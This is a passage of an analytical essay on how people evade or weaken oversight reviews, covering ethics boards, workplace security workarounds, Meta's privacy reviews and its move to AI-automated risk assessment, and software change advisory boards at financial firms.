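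They registered the board with HHS anyway, through an online form. They then named it in an application for an assurance, a promise to follow federal ethics rules that an organisation must make before it can receive HHS money for research on people. HHS approved the application. The law required the department to consider whether the board was adequate, but three employees were handling about 300 registrations and 300 applications a month. Officials told the GAO that they did not check whether the information was true and would not think it worthwhile even with more staff, because the later application for funding would probably expose any lies. But representatives of one board that had rejected the device said the assurance number on the company's website had made the company look credible.

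One approval in three attempts is weak evidence of how often boards fail. Even if the GAO had chosen the boards at random, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 1% to 91%. Instead, it picked boards with light paperwork, which probably raised the chance of approval, and sent them an amateurish protocol, which probably lowered it. The GAO also tested no university boards, so its results cannot show that independent boards are worse.

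The sting does show that a board in good standing could approve a dangerous study from a company that did not exist. Coast's name appeared on more than 70 assurances for real researchers, and it had approved protocols for drugs from major pharmaceutical companies. The comparison between the three boards is also useful, because all of them saw the same device and they differed in whether anyone asked for evidence. Coast agreed to take on no new FDA-regulated studies, and Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reports that Coast then announced it would close. OHRP added notices to its web pages warning that registration does not mean it has judged a board competent.

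### Picking the board, the label and the details

A sponsor that can choose its board cares less about the average board than about the most lenient one. Submitting a protocol to one board after another until somebody approves it is known as board shopping. Suppose each board has a chance *p* of approving a certain bad study, and that boards decide independently. The chance that at least one of *n* boards approves it is:

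1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each board has only a 10% chance of approving a study, a sponsor that tries ten boards has a 65% chance of getting approval, and one that tries twenty has an 88% chance. A sponsor that knows the boards' reputations will not need ten attempts. Raising the standard of the typical board would therefore do little to stop a determined sponsor. Requiring each board to learn what the previous ones had decided would help more.

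Nobody knows how common the practice is. The FDA decided not to ban it, and according to a news report cited by Spellecy and May, the agency thought it was uncommon. But when a sponsor withdraws before the vote, there is no refusal to count. Federal rules for emergency research without consent do require sponsors to tell other boards about a rejection. Spellecy and May describe a multicentre trial that was withdrawn from one institution when rejection was imminent, to avoid having to tell the other boards.

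Other researchers keep the same board but describe the work so that it gets less scrutiny. The University of Pittsburgh exempted Gerald Schatten's part in Hwang Woo-Suk's discredited stem-cell research from full review, based on information that Schatten had supplied. Calling a study "quality improvement" can have a similar effect, though the evidence there points more to confusion than to evasion. *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research* describes boards that, without clear guidelines, risk applying inconsistent standards to research on improving care. A researcher could easily choose the wrong label by accident, so one who does it deliberately can plausibly claim it was a mistake.

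Matot and colleagues' study of a year of articles in *Critical Care Medicine* gives a rough idea of how much published work goes without ethics review. *Do chiropractic college faculty understand informed consent* reports that they found 24% of the articles had not been through a board. Of those, 27% were retrospective studies, many of which may legitimately be exempt, but 18% used invasive procedures. These invasive studies made up about 4% of all the journal's articles that year. That figure is an upper limit on evasion in this group, since some authors may have had a valid reason for going without review.

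A researcher can also submit the right form to the right board and leave out what matters. *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* (2006) describes an anonymous questionnaire that Patricia Keith-Spiegel and Gerald Koocher sent to more than 1,000 investigators, of whom about 400 to 600 replied. Some described padding their protocols with boring detail while omitting the controversial parts. One routinely began collecting data before approval because she thought the board was too slow. Another, after losing two appeals, submitted a paper with made-up data to a journal and wrote that the procedures had followed the board's instructions. These accounts don't show how many researchers use such methods, and people with a grievance may have been the most likely to reply.

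### The approval number that appeared in 258 papers

The best-documented case of researchers working outside their approvals comes from the IHU-Méditerranée Infection, a large research hospital in Marseille that became famous for promoting hydroxychloroquine against COVID-19. In *Raising concerns on questionable ethics approvals*, Frank, Florens and colleagues (2023) report finding the same approval number, 09-022, in 248 papers. Papers can properly share a number, for instance when they draw on samples that one approval covered, but these papers reported on stool, urine and vaginal secretions, from adults and children, in countries including France, Senegal and Saudi Arabia. Frank and colleagues could not obtain the original approval, so they could only infer that it did not cover such a wide range of research.

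Frank, Bik and colleagues later obtained approval 09-022, along with 22 others, through France's procedure for access to public documents. *Follow-up investigation of ethics approvals and regulatory compliance in publications* (2026) reports that the approval covered growing bacteria from stool samples the laboratory already had, but excluded taking new samples for research. By then 258 papers had cited it, and they judged that it could not have covered at least 235 of them. Another eight were too vague to judge, which leaves 15 that might have been in order.

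There were similar mismatches with the other documents. Eighteen unrelated studies, including one of tuberculosis screening, cited the approval for a trial of insecticide-treated clothing against body lice. A trial of hydroxychloroquine in 80 COVID-19 patients cited an approval for research into why people medicate themselves. Frank and colleagues compared 374 papers with the 23 approval documents they cited and concluded that at least three-quarters of the papers fell outside the approvals' scope (the article gives 304 in one place and 283 in another). They have concerns about 853 of the institute's papers, including 343 that mention no approval.

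The institute's committee would have offered little protection even to researchers who stayed within its approvals. French government inspectors found that its six members were either close to the institute or had a direct interest in its research. The form they used did not set out the study protocol or the patients' condition, so they could hardly judge how a study would be run. French law also requires an independent regional committee to approve studies that go beyond ordinary care. Of 85 papers that explicitly described such forward-looking research, only eight reported that approval. The institute's researchers thus bypassed outside review, while the internal committee approved work it could not properly assess. This happened without a commercial fee, which supports Lemmens and Elliott's concession about academic committees.

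Frank and colleagues openly criticize the institute, and they could not have a second person check every paper. When two assessors disagreed, the team kept the milder assessment, and it dropped 18 papers after editors had cleared up the concerns. An ethics committee at the affiliated university examined 269 papers and thought that only two might have problems. However, a separate report that the university commissioned on eight papers found fault with all of them, and journals have since retracted all eight. In total, editors have retracted 64 of the institute's papers and attached formal expressions of concern to 270. The journals' decisions have so far mostly supported the critics, though many cases remain open.

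Frank and colleagues investigated this institute because they already suspected it, so its record doesn't show how often the same thing happens elsewhere. Their method could be used more widely, because anyone can search for an approval number that appears in too many papers, but it works only on researchers who print the number. It would also miss someone who obtained approval for a blood test and then quietly took twice as much blood. The method depends on journals taking an interest too, and in 2023 only 19 of the 85 that the critics had contacted had replied. One journal that had published 135 of the suspect papers had many of the institute's staff on its editorial board.

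### Whether unfair boards breed deceit

*The IRB paradox* (Keith-Spiegel and Koocher, 2005) argues that responding to such cases with stricter enforcement could backfire. People judge an authority partly by whether its procedures are consistent, unbiased and open to correction, and partly by whether it treats them politely and explains its decisions. Investigators who feel that a board has treated them unfairly may feel no obligation to it and start to deceive it, and the board will seldom find out. A board that is too zealous in protecting participants could therefore end up knowing less about what investigators do to them.

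Koocher recalls wanting to ask seriously ill adolescents in his own research whether they ever worried about dying. Other researchers had asked hundreds of young people the same question without reported harm. One doctor on the board said that you can't ask children such things, and others began to waver. Koocher pointed to the evidence and the board let him go ahead. A less confident researcher might have dropped the question, or asked it anyway and left it off the form.

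The survey answers fit this argument, but they also fit the simpler explanation that researchers evade review when it delays their work too much. Koocher himself mentions investigators who support dozens of staff and fear laying them off if funding lapses. They have reason to evade review even if the board is courteous. People who have deceived a board also have reason to remember it as unjust. If resentment is the cause, a board could reduce deceit by explaining its decisions, even if they took just as long. If delay is the cause, explanations would change little and the board would need to work faster.

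Keith-Spiegel and Koocher planned an experiment on this, described in their grant summary on Grantome. People would read a story about an investigator's misconduct in which the review board had acted either justly or unjustly. Keith-Spiegel and Koocher expected readers to judge the misconduct less serious when the board had been unjust. Even that result would only show what people are willing to excuse, which might differ from what they do themselves. A more direct test would have boards explain their decisions fully to some researchers and not to others, then compare the approved protocols with what each group went on to do.

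Spellecy and May go further and treat widespread evasion as a possible sign that the rules are defective. Some rules are so detailed that they obstruct ordinary work. For example, certain studies that enrol prisoners need approval from the Secretary of Health and Human Services. Others are so vague that nobody can tell how to comply. One requires unspecified "additional safeguards" for adults who cannot fully understand the decision to take part. Spellecy and May would have boards presume that a consent form is adequate unless they can give a reason to change it, which seems sensible for minor wording. The broader argument that evasion points to defective rules needs care, because people also evade clear and useful rules. Spellecy and May say plainly that they do not mean to excuse cheating.

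The size of the burden depends on what counts as one. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* (Silberman and Kahn, 2011) reports that many researchers strongly support review but object to requirements that add nothing to participants' protection. By that definition, a six-week wait is a burden if the board only makes minor wording changes, but not if it notices that the drug damages the kidneys. Measuring burden in this sense requires a measure of protection, which the field lacks. Studies of delay can still show whether a reform saves time. Requiring a single board for research at several sites was supposed to save time, but *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"*, by a critic of the system, cites later research which concluded that the policy had often shifted or increased the burden.

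### Studies that nobody proposes

Defenders of ethics review can reply that all this evidence misses the dangerous plans that researchers repair or drop before submitting a protocol, which may be where a board does most of its good. In a small example from the GAO's undercover test, the investigators gave up when two boards asked for documents that would have taken real expertise to produce, so neither board had to prove that the company was fake. But the investigators were only posing as researchers, and someone with a real product and money at stake might have tried harder.

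From 1932 the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of Black men, many with syphilis, in a study at Tuskegee. Penicillin had become the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the men until a press report exposed the study in 1972. In 1974 Congress passed the law that requires review boards. Researchers would be unlikely to submit that protocol to a board today, but the boards are not the only reason, because the scandal also changed what researchers, journalists and the public would tolerate.

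Deterrence can also stop good research. Koocher says some reasonable studies never happen because local boards set the barriers too high. Spellecy and May point out that researchers long left children and pregnant women out of trials in the name of protection, though both writers also blame sponsors who feared lawsuits. As a result, doctors today give children many drugs that have never been tested on children.

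## What do staff do when security and privacy reviews slow them down?

Office staff run into security rules every day, when they log in, open an attachment or take a file to a meeting, whereas a medical researcher may deal with an ethics board only a few times a year. Following each rule takes little time, and few people who bend one would call it cheating. Product teams face larger but less frequent checks before a launch. Managers usually judge both groups on the work they finish rather than on how carefully they handle security or privacy.

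### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees weighed the drawbacks of complying against the benefits, for themselves and for the company. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people will put up with only so much effort for the sake of security, a limit they called the compliance budget. Every security demand uses some of it, and people stop complying when it runs out.

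An accountant might tolerate about 15 minutes of security work a day. She spends 5 minutes logging in to her systems, 4 connecting securely from home, and 5 encrypting files before she shares them. That adds up to 14 minutes, so she does it all. Then the security team introduces a form for every file that leaves the company, which takes her another 4 minutes a day and brings the total to 18. She will probably drop whichever task she can skip without anyone noticing. She can't work without logging in, and somebody would chase her for a missing form, so she stops encrypting. If encryption prevented more harm than the form does, adding the form has made the company less secure, even though the form is sensible on its own.

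The model of when avoiding review is worthwhile compared delay and refusal with the risk of detection, but it treated each review separately. The compliance budget implies that how burdensome a demand is depends on how many others the same person already faces. A company that tests a new rule on people with few other rules to follow will therefore overestimate how many staff will obey it. Departments may also add too many rules, because each benefits from its own rule while all of them draw on the same employees' patience.

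Seventeen interviews can show that people think about security in this way, but they can't measure anyone's budget. They also can't show whether compliance collapses at some limit or declines gradually. A company could find out by introducing a new demand for a randomly chosen half of its staff and watching whether they begin to neglect the older rules.

### Shadow security in a multinational company

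Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed interviews with 118 British and US-based employees of one large multinational. The interviewers asked about employees' experience of the company's security policies and did not press them to admit breaking any. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 described taking active steps to protect it. But 53 said that security measures had blocked their main work, and many had found another way to get it done.

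| What got in the way | What staff did instead | Employees who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that blocked a task | Used unapproved methods, such as renaming a file to get it past a filter | 43 |
| Slow IT support and access procedures | Devised their own solutions | 38 |
| Too many passwords to remember | Wrote them down | 37 |
| Long waits for access to a system | Used a colleague's login | 13 |
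| Problems with the remote connection | Kept working copies on their laptops | 12 |

The rows overlap because one person could mention more than one workaround. One new team member waited about four months for access to the systems he needed and used other people's logins in the meantime. By then he was about to leave. Another employee said that renaming files was the first trick colleagues had taught him. A third had no encrypted memory stick, so he moved files on an ordinary one and deleted them afterwards, although deleted files can often be recovered.

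Kirlappos and colleagues called these practices shadow security, after "shadow IT", the software and equipment that staff obtain without going through the IT department. Staff were still trying to keep the company's information safe, but in ways that its security specialists and senior managers usually could not see. For example, people who wrote down their passwords often took care to protect the piece of paper.

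Line managers were closer to what staff did day to day. Fifty-seven employees said they learned what security meant in practice by talking to their manager or colleagues, and 29 said that managers controlled access to information. Yet the three managers in the sample had received no security training, and one said the rules she gave her team were her own. Kirlappos and colleagues concluded that managers were complicit in the workarounds, mainly because they also put productivity first. Because the sample included so few managers, that conclusion rests mostly on what staff said about them.

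Eight employees said that their warnings had no effect, including one who had objected when a contractor received a laptop with a director's files still on it. If complaining achieves nothing, staff may stop, and the security team may then take their silence as a sign that the rules are working.

Shared logins also make it harder for auditors to find people who bypass a review. If a new colleague uses Anna's login, the access log will show only Anna, who has permission, so an auditor who compares the log with the list of approved users will find no discrepancy.

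The study doesn't show how common such practices are elsewhere. The company recruited volunteers through its newsletter, its chief information security officer encouraged them to take part, and each received the equivalent of $40. These volunteers may care more about security than their colleagues do, or have more to complain about. The interviewers did not ask everyone about every workaround, so the counts are probably too low even for the people interviewed. Employees also have reason to blame an awkward rule rather than their own impatience. Angela Sasse worked on both this study and the one that introduced the compliance budget, so a study by an independent group would add more evidence than another one involving her.

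Kirlappos and colleagues recommend that companies learn from workarounds instead of trying to eliminate them. If 13 people are sharing logins because access takes months, faster access would help more than another poster about passwords. A workaround shows that something is wrong with the rule, but it isn't necessarily a safe replacement. The memory-stick user, for example, thought his method was merely imperfect and may not have known that someone could recover the files.

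### How a product team can pass a review without revealing much

A pre-launch review usually begins with a questionnaire about what the product does, what data it uses and who will receive that data. The answers determine whether the product gets a quick check or a full examination. In a full security review, specialists often use threat modelling, listing what an attacker might try and what would stop each attempt. A privacy specialist might ask whether the product needs a user's location at all. The reviewers then set requirements, such as deleting the data after 30 days, and the team must show it has met them before launch. If the team can't meet a requirement in time, it can ask for an exception.

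The team can weaken this process by submitting late. People who see only the finished work usually have to accept it, as Aghion and Tirole noted of directors and thesis examiners. One reason is that changes take longer late in a project. Moving an app's messages to safer storage might take a week at the start and three months just before launch, when ten other components depend on the old storage. A reviewer who thinks the improvement is worth a month's delay would demand it at the start but not just before launch, though the danger to users is the same. Many teams submit late without intending to weaken the review, because they can't describe a product until they have decided what to build.

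A team can also rate its own product's risk too low. If a low-risk product gets instant approval while a high-risk one waits ten days, a team that honestly chooses "high" loses $500,000, at the earlier example's $50,000 per day of delay. If the company speeds up only the low-risk track, fewer teams will skip the questionnaire, but more will want to land on the fast track, so some box-ticking will replace some of the routing around. The questionnaire can reduce this temptation by asking for facts that somebody can check in the code, such as "Does it send users' contact lists to another company?", instead of opinions, such as "Is this product high-risk?"

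Even an accurate description of a product may leave out risks that come from other products. Facebook told parents that children using Messenger Kids, its messaging app for under-13s, could communicate only with contacts their parents had approved. According to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause* (2023), the technical safeguards did not work with a feature of the ordinary Messenger app that let users add people to a video call already in progress. From November 2018 until Facebook fixed the problem in January 2019, children could end up on calls with people their parents had not approved. The FTC attributes this to a coding error and does not describe any review of the feature, but the case shows how a reviewer could carefully study a description of the children's app and still miss the problem.

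Exceptions cause trouble more slowly. If a security team grants ten a month and each lasts six months, about 60 will be open at any time, which one person can track. If none expires, 600 will be open after five years, and many of the engineers who asked for them will have changed jobs. Exceptions can also combine. One might let an old server go without security updates, and another might let a contractor connect to the same network from outside. The person who approved the second may not have known about the first.

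An expiry date helps only if people let the exception end. If teams renew every exception every six months, the company will still have 600 after five years, and its reviewers will have to handle about 100 renewals a month on top of new requests. They would probably approve most of the renewals without reading them. An automatic cut-off avoids this if it works. In April 2018 Facebook announced that apps would lose access to a user's nonpublic data if the user had not opened them for 90 days. The FTC found that Facebook kept sharing data with some of these apps from the day the feature launched, and says the company gave misleading assurances about the limit from 2018 to June 2020. Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) describes this as a coding oversight that the company discovered, fixed and disclosed itself, and adds that no app received data contrary to users'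 privacy settings.

People also often keep access they no longer need. Nineteen of the employees in Kirlappos and colleagues' study worried about how their company managed access. One knew of five or six people who still had the password after leaving the company or moving elsewhere in it.

Much of this can happen among people who care about privacy. Ari Ezra Waldman, a law professor, applied Edelman's ideas about symbolic compliance to privacy in technology companies. His book *Industry Unbound* (2021) draws on scores of interviews with people in the industry and on internal company documents. Waldman argues that companies turn privacy law into routine paperwork and also influence how their employees understand privacy. For example, an engineer who has learned to think of privacy as a matter of consent notices may complete an assessment sincerely without asking whether the product should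 collect the data at all. If Waldman is right, better enforcement of the questionnaire would achieve little, because even honest answers would leave out the main risk. However, interviews cannot establish how many assessments changed a product, which would require comparing designs before and after review.

### What outside assessors said about Facebook's privacy programme

Facebook, renamed Meta in 2021, has an unusually long record of privacy reviews, although much of it is secret. In 2012 the company settled charges that it had let outside developers see information that users thought they had restricted. The settlement required a privacy programme and regular assessments by an independent firm.

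In 2017 the accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls were operating with "sufficient effectiveness", according to EPIC (2018), a privacy campaign group that obtained a redacted copy of the report. By then Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested the personal data of 87 million users, a scandal that became public in 2018. According to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*, PwC's next report, covering the two years to 2019, found that Facebook had not properly vetted new products and features. Facebook's vetting may have got worse between the two reports, but it seems at least as likely that PwC looked harder once Congress, the press and the FTC were asking the same questions.

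The government's 2019 complaint alleged, among other things, that Facebook had never run a privacy programme reasonably designed to deal with the risks. The complaint led to an order, which took effect in 2020, that required product reviews and a new assessor. Facebook paid $5 billion and chose the consulting firm Protiviti as its assessor, with the approval of the FTC's staff and the Department of Justice.

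Protiviti's first report covered the six months to April 2021. Swift (2021), in *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, quotes its finding that the new programme was "logical and appropriately comprehensive" but had gaps and weaknesses that called for substantial further work. For one process, whose name the FTC blacked out, Protiviti examined how product changes entered it, whether it identified risks, and whether anyone enforced the fixes. Those are the right things to test because they cover both work that never reaches reviewers and work that reviewers approve without proper scrutiny. But the results are also blacked out, as are the numbers of documents Protiviti read and people it interviewed. Meta told Swift that the redactions protected confidential commercial information and were standard practice.

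In May 2023 the FTC used this report to argue that Facebook had failed to establish an effective privacy programme and that the deficiencies posed substantial risks to the public. According to the FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order*, this was the third time the agency had needed to address the company's handling of privacy and security. The FTC proposed to bar Meta from releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. The public version of the order has a section on Meta's privacy review, but the FTC blacked out the findings there too.

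Meta objected that the FTC was relying on the first six months of a 20-year agreement, and that Protiviti had found the essential elements in place. Meta expected to have spent more than $5 billion on the privacy programme by the end of 2023, and said that each month it reviewed an average of 1,200 products and features before release. That is nearly 60 every working day, but the figure doesn't show how many reviews changed anything, and reviewers with that many forms to get through may not have long for each.

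Both sides had some support in the same report. A new programme of this size would have had gaps in its first six months even if the company was trying hard, and the FTC acted before the assessor's next findings were available. But Facebook had already been under a privacy order for eight years when the new one took effect. Without the redacted passages, outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses in the privacy review were missing signatures or risks that it failed to catch.

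A law firm's commentary, *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors' Data* (2023), complained that the proposed pause would make the assessor "the master of all new launches" across Meta's services. The pause would have given Meta a strong reason to close the gaps. But it might also have made honest assessment harder, because reporting one material weakness would have stopped every release at a company with billions of users. A rule that stopped only the products affected by a weakness would have put less pressure on the assessor to find nothing.

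Meta has since argued in federal court in Washington that the court has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement and the FTC has no power over it, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. In a separate case, a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion for lying to the public about its privacy practices, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. That ruling concerned Meta's public statements, so it is not direct evidence of how well the company reviewed its products.

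### Meta's plan to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments

While that dispute continued, Meta changed its review process. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. These covered privacy and "integrity", Meta's term for issues including violent content and the spread of falsehoods. Until then, human assessors had done almost all of this work, and new features could not go out to billions of users without their approval.

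Under Meta's new process, a product team completes a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision lists risk areas and requirements the team must meet, and the team itself verifies that it has met them before launch. People still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks or where the team wants more advice. But human review is no longer the default, and the team decides whether to ask for it. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told employees in March 2025 that the company was "empowering product teams".

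Several former employees objected. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that the company judges them on how quickly they launch products and not primarily on privacy. In Krieger's experience, some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking that missed significant risks. A former executive who spoke anonymously to Allyn and Bond expected faster launches with less scrutiny to cause more harm. Another called the change almost self-defeating, because outsiders regularly find problems in Meta's products that the company should have taken more seriously.

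Krieger accepted that automation could streamline the reviews but objected to taking it too far. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, was more favourable. She pointed out that people can do only so much in a given time, and thought that automated systems could cut duplicated effort if humans kept a check on them. With nearly 60 reviews a day, that limit matters. We should compare the AI system with the human reviews that Meta ran, some of which were probably hurried, rather than with a review by an expert with plenty of time.

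Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for novel and complex issues. Yet the documents that Allyn and Bond saw showed that it was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Both can be true, because a change in a sensitive area can still be trivial, as moving a button in an app for teenagers may be. Much therefore depends on who decides whether a change is trivial. If the system classifies a project from the team's own answers, overlooking a risk will tend to get the team an instant decision. Krieger's complaint that engineers are not privacy experts matters most here, since someone who doesn't recognise a risk can't report it or ask for a second opinion.

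The campaign group EPIC argues in *Does Meta Care About User Safety* that assessing a product's risks requires understanding who will use it, in what setting and how it will affect other people, as well as its technical structure. An AI system could in principle consider all this, and modern ones can draw on a great deal of information about how people behave. But it would need the relevant facts, and a short questionnaire might not contain them.

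Meta also said that it audits the decisions its system makes on projects that no human assesses. Suppose the company still reviews 1,200 products and features a month, automates 90% of the decisions, or 1,080, and gets 11 of those wrong, about 1%. If auditors check 100 of the automated decisions at random each month, they have about a 66% chance of finding at least one wrong decision, so within a few months they would almost certainly learn that the system makes mistakes. But any particular mistake has only about a 9% chance of being in the sample, so most of the faulty products would still reach the public. The auditors must also look at the product itself. If a team wrongly says that its app doesn't share location data, the system's decision may be correct given that answer but wrong for the actual app.

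Users in the European Union may have more protection because, according to the internal documents, Meta's Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions about EU products and user data. If the Irish office uses more human review, Meta could compare its decisions with the automated ones for the same features. Disagreements would help Meta identify decisions to re-examine, though they wouldn't prove which decision was right.

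### What has happened since

Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), citing the New York Times. Most of those laid off had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. Protti told staff that replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more consistent, automated process had produced more accurate and reliable results. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reports that he also credited improvements in the company's technical controls.

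If the reviewers mostly handled routine forms, Meta may have lost little by letting them go. But it was relying on human experts for difficult cases and for audits of the automated ones, and people often learn to recognise difficult cases by working through many ordinary ones. With fewer reviewers, teams might also hesitate to ask for human review if they had to wait longer for it.

By March 2026 Meta had combined its privacy, safety and security reviews in a single programme. It handles tens of thousands of reviews a year, according to Protti (2026) in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. An AI system fills in key documents in advance, tells teams which requirements apply, and scans product proposals for possible problems while engineers are still writing the code. In most cases it makes a first pass and human experts "double check" for accuracy. Protti says the goal is a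 culture in which manual processes are the fallback rather than the default.

Some of these changes address real weaknesses. A system that checks a product during development can raise a problem while it is still easy to fix, which removes much of the advantage of submitting late. If the system takes its answers from the product's own code and documents, it depends less on how the team describes the work. But engineers may accept whatever the system has filled in, just as a reviewer may accept a low rating without reading it. Protti does not explain whether the experts check every decision or only some, or whether they do so before launch. He writes that the results are clear but gives no error rates for the system or for the human reviews it replaced.

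Meta has also been building controls that don't depend on a review form. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's engineers enforce privacy requirements at the point where software gains access to data, and keep them in force as the data move between systems. Suppose a rule forbids the advertising system to use phone numbers that people supplied for account security. This kind of control could block the request even if the team had never mentioned phone numbers in its questionnaire. Someone would still have to recognize that the rule was needed, and the control offers little help with questions such as whether a new feature will encourage bullying. Automatically enforcing known rules should, however, leave reviewers more time for dangers that no rule yet covers.

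Meta has published better evidence about another use of AI, moderating posts. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays employees' complaints, first reported by the Guardian, that AI systems often miss nuance and remove posts that should stay up. Meta responded that in its own tests, the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content and found 10% more actual violations. These figures don't measure the quality of launch reviews, which involve a different kind of judgement, but they show that Meta can compare its AI systems with people when it wants to. Mistakes are also easier to discover in moderation, because a user whose post is removed can appeal, whereas a product team that receives a mistaken approval has no reason to appeal and may not know about the mistake.

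## Does approval by a board or a colleague make software changes safer?

It should be easier with software changes than in most fields to compare what reviewers approved with what happened next. A faulty change to a bank's payment system usually brings complaints the same day, while a privacy mistake can stay in a product for months before anyone notices. Large organisations also make thousands of software changes a year and log most of them.

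### How a change reaches the live system

A developer writes a change on a separate copy of the code, then opens a pull request, which shows colleagues which lines would differ. Automated tests run, and a colleague reads the lines and may ask for corrections. Once she approves, the developer merges the change into the team's main version. At some companies, software then puts it into live use within minutes. At others, the team must also file a request that explains the change's purpose, its risks and how to undo it, then wait for approval from a manager or a change advisory board. If the request is approved, engineers install the change at an arranged time, often at night, and watch for problems.

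Organisations usually sort changes by risk. A standard change is routine, such as renewing a security certificate, and often has standing approval. *Implementing Technology Change Successes and Pitfalls in Financial Services* (Moyle, Traill and Tyndall, 2021) defines a major change as one with high risk or high impact. Moving customers' accounts to a new database would be an example. An emergency change repairs something that has broken or is about to break, so engineers make it with fewer checks and may seek formal approval afterwards. A team that chooses the category itself has the same temptation as a product team that rates its own risk.

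### A million changes at British financial firms

In February 2021 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, published a review of how they change their technology. The review covered 23 firms that made about a million changes to live systems in 2019 (S&P Global, 2021), and it also used questionnaires and workshops. According to Pinsent Masons' *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers*, some 1.6% of all changes led to an incident, for a total of 13,767. The rate was 3.8% for major changes, which caused about 2,600 incidents, and 1.5% for emergency changes.

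Dividing the incidents by the rates gives about 68,000 major changes out of roughly 860,000. The FCA analysed over a million changes, so the overall rate probably leaves some out. Major changes made up about 8% of changes but caused 19% of the incidents. Failed changes also tend to do more damage than other faults. Simmons & Simmons quote the FCA's finding that changes caused 7.4% of incidents that affected customers, but 24% of incidents firms classed as high severity.

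The boards approved over 90% of major changes, which led the FCA to question how well they worked as a check. Osborne Clarke's *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021) calls this a tendency towards rubber-stamping and asks whether the members were competent to judge. A high approval rate could also mean that teams had fixed problems in their changes before submitting them, as with Board A.

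The number of changes is more troubling. Each firm made an average of nearly 3,000 major changes in the year, or about 57 a week. If a board reviewed all of them at a weekly two-hour meeting, it would have about two minutes for each, which is too little time even for an expert to examine a plan for moving a database. Some boards may have met more often, read the requests beforehand or reviewed only some of the changes.

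Boards may also help by coordinating changes. According to Simmons & Simmons, the FCA suggested that they act more as "flight control" than as an assurance function. Suppose a bank's payments team wants to replace a database on Friday night, when the mobile team plans to release an app that reads from it. Each team's tests pass because neither tests the other's change. A board that moves the app to Monday prevents an outage, but its records show only two approvals and no rejections. Moyle and colleagues report that the FCA found dependence on other projects to be the most consistent threat to a successful change, so this kind of coordination could matter a great deal. Measuring it would require counting the changes that boards moved or combined.

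The 3.8% failure rate of major changes does not show whether the boards helped. Major changes are riskier to begin with, and participants in the FCA's workshops blamed their complexity and the difficulty of splitting them into smaller pieces. Without the boards, the rate could have been the same 3.8%, if they prevented no incidents, or 5.7%, if they prevented a third of the incidents that would otherwise have occurred.

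The FCA found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents, and took this as a sign that good governance reduces incidents. Staff may well get better at using a process as they become familiar with it. But firms often replace their arrangements after a run of failures, so new arrangements will be most common at firms with fragile systems. In a sample of 23 firms, a few like this could produce the whole pattern.

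Smaller, more frequent releases and less reliance on old technology were also associated with more success. These tend to occur together, so it is hard to credit any one of them. A firm with modern systems can release small changes every day, while one with a 30-year-old mainframe may have to bundle them into a few large releases whatever its board does.

### Emergency changes, and changes the board never sees

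Emergency changes get less approval than other changes, but in the FCA's sample they failed very slightly less often. If approval prevented many failures, we would expect them to fail more often. The FCA was not sure why they didn't, and suggested that people might be more alert to risk in an emergency, or that an incident might already be open. If one is open, engineers may add a note about a failed repair to the existing record, and the failure will not count as a new incident. Repairs may also be smaller than other changes, and the people making them are usually watching the system closely.

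Some changes labelled as emergencies may be routine. A team that misses the board's Thursday meeting can avoid a week's delay by calling Friday's release an urgent fix. If half of a firm's emergency changes were routine ones that failed 0.5% of the time, and the other half were genuine repairs that failed 2.5% of the time, the combined failure rate would be 1.5%. The FCA found that same rate, even though genuine repairs in this example are much riskier than other changes. Nobody knows whether British firms mislabelled changes this way, but an auditor could find out by matching each emergency change to the fault it was meant to fix.

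A large number of emergency changes does not prove evasion. According to the FCA report quoted in Investment Executive's *Digital glitches get stitches*, firms with less old technology deployed a smaller proportion of their changes as emergencies, and those changes were more likely to work. Old systems break more often and are harder to repair, so tightening the rules for emergency changes might only lengthen outages.

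Suppliers can also change software without the board reviewing it. Outside teams did 30% of the development work at the firms in the sample, but Pinsent Masons report that most of the firms did not track third-party changes. A bank that rents its payment software may learn about an update only when something stops working. Suppliers' changes accounted for about 4% of the technology failures that firms reported to the FCA in 2019, and stricter boards at those firms would not reduce such failures.

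Staff at the Swedish bank Swedbank changed a system without getting approval. Finansinspektionen's *Remark and administrative fine* (2023), a decision by Sweden's financial regulator, describes the change, which the bank made on 28 April 2022 to help it comply with new EU sanctions. The system supported 49 critical services, including online and mobile banking. Because the work fell outside the bank's usual maintenance hours, its change advisory board should have assessed it. Staff did not ask the board, file a formal request, assess the risks or prepare a recovery plan. The bank also did not tell the supplier that had built the system, although the supplier had earlier said it was unsure about the idea.

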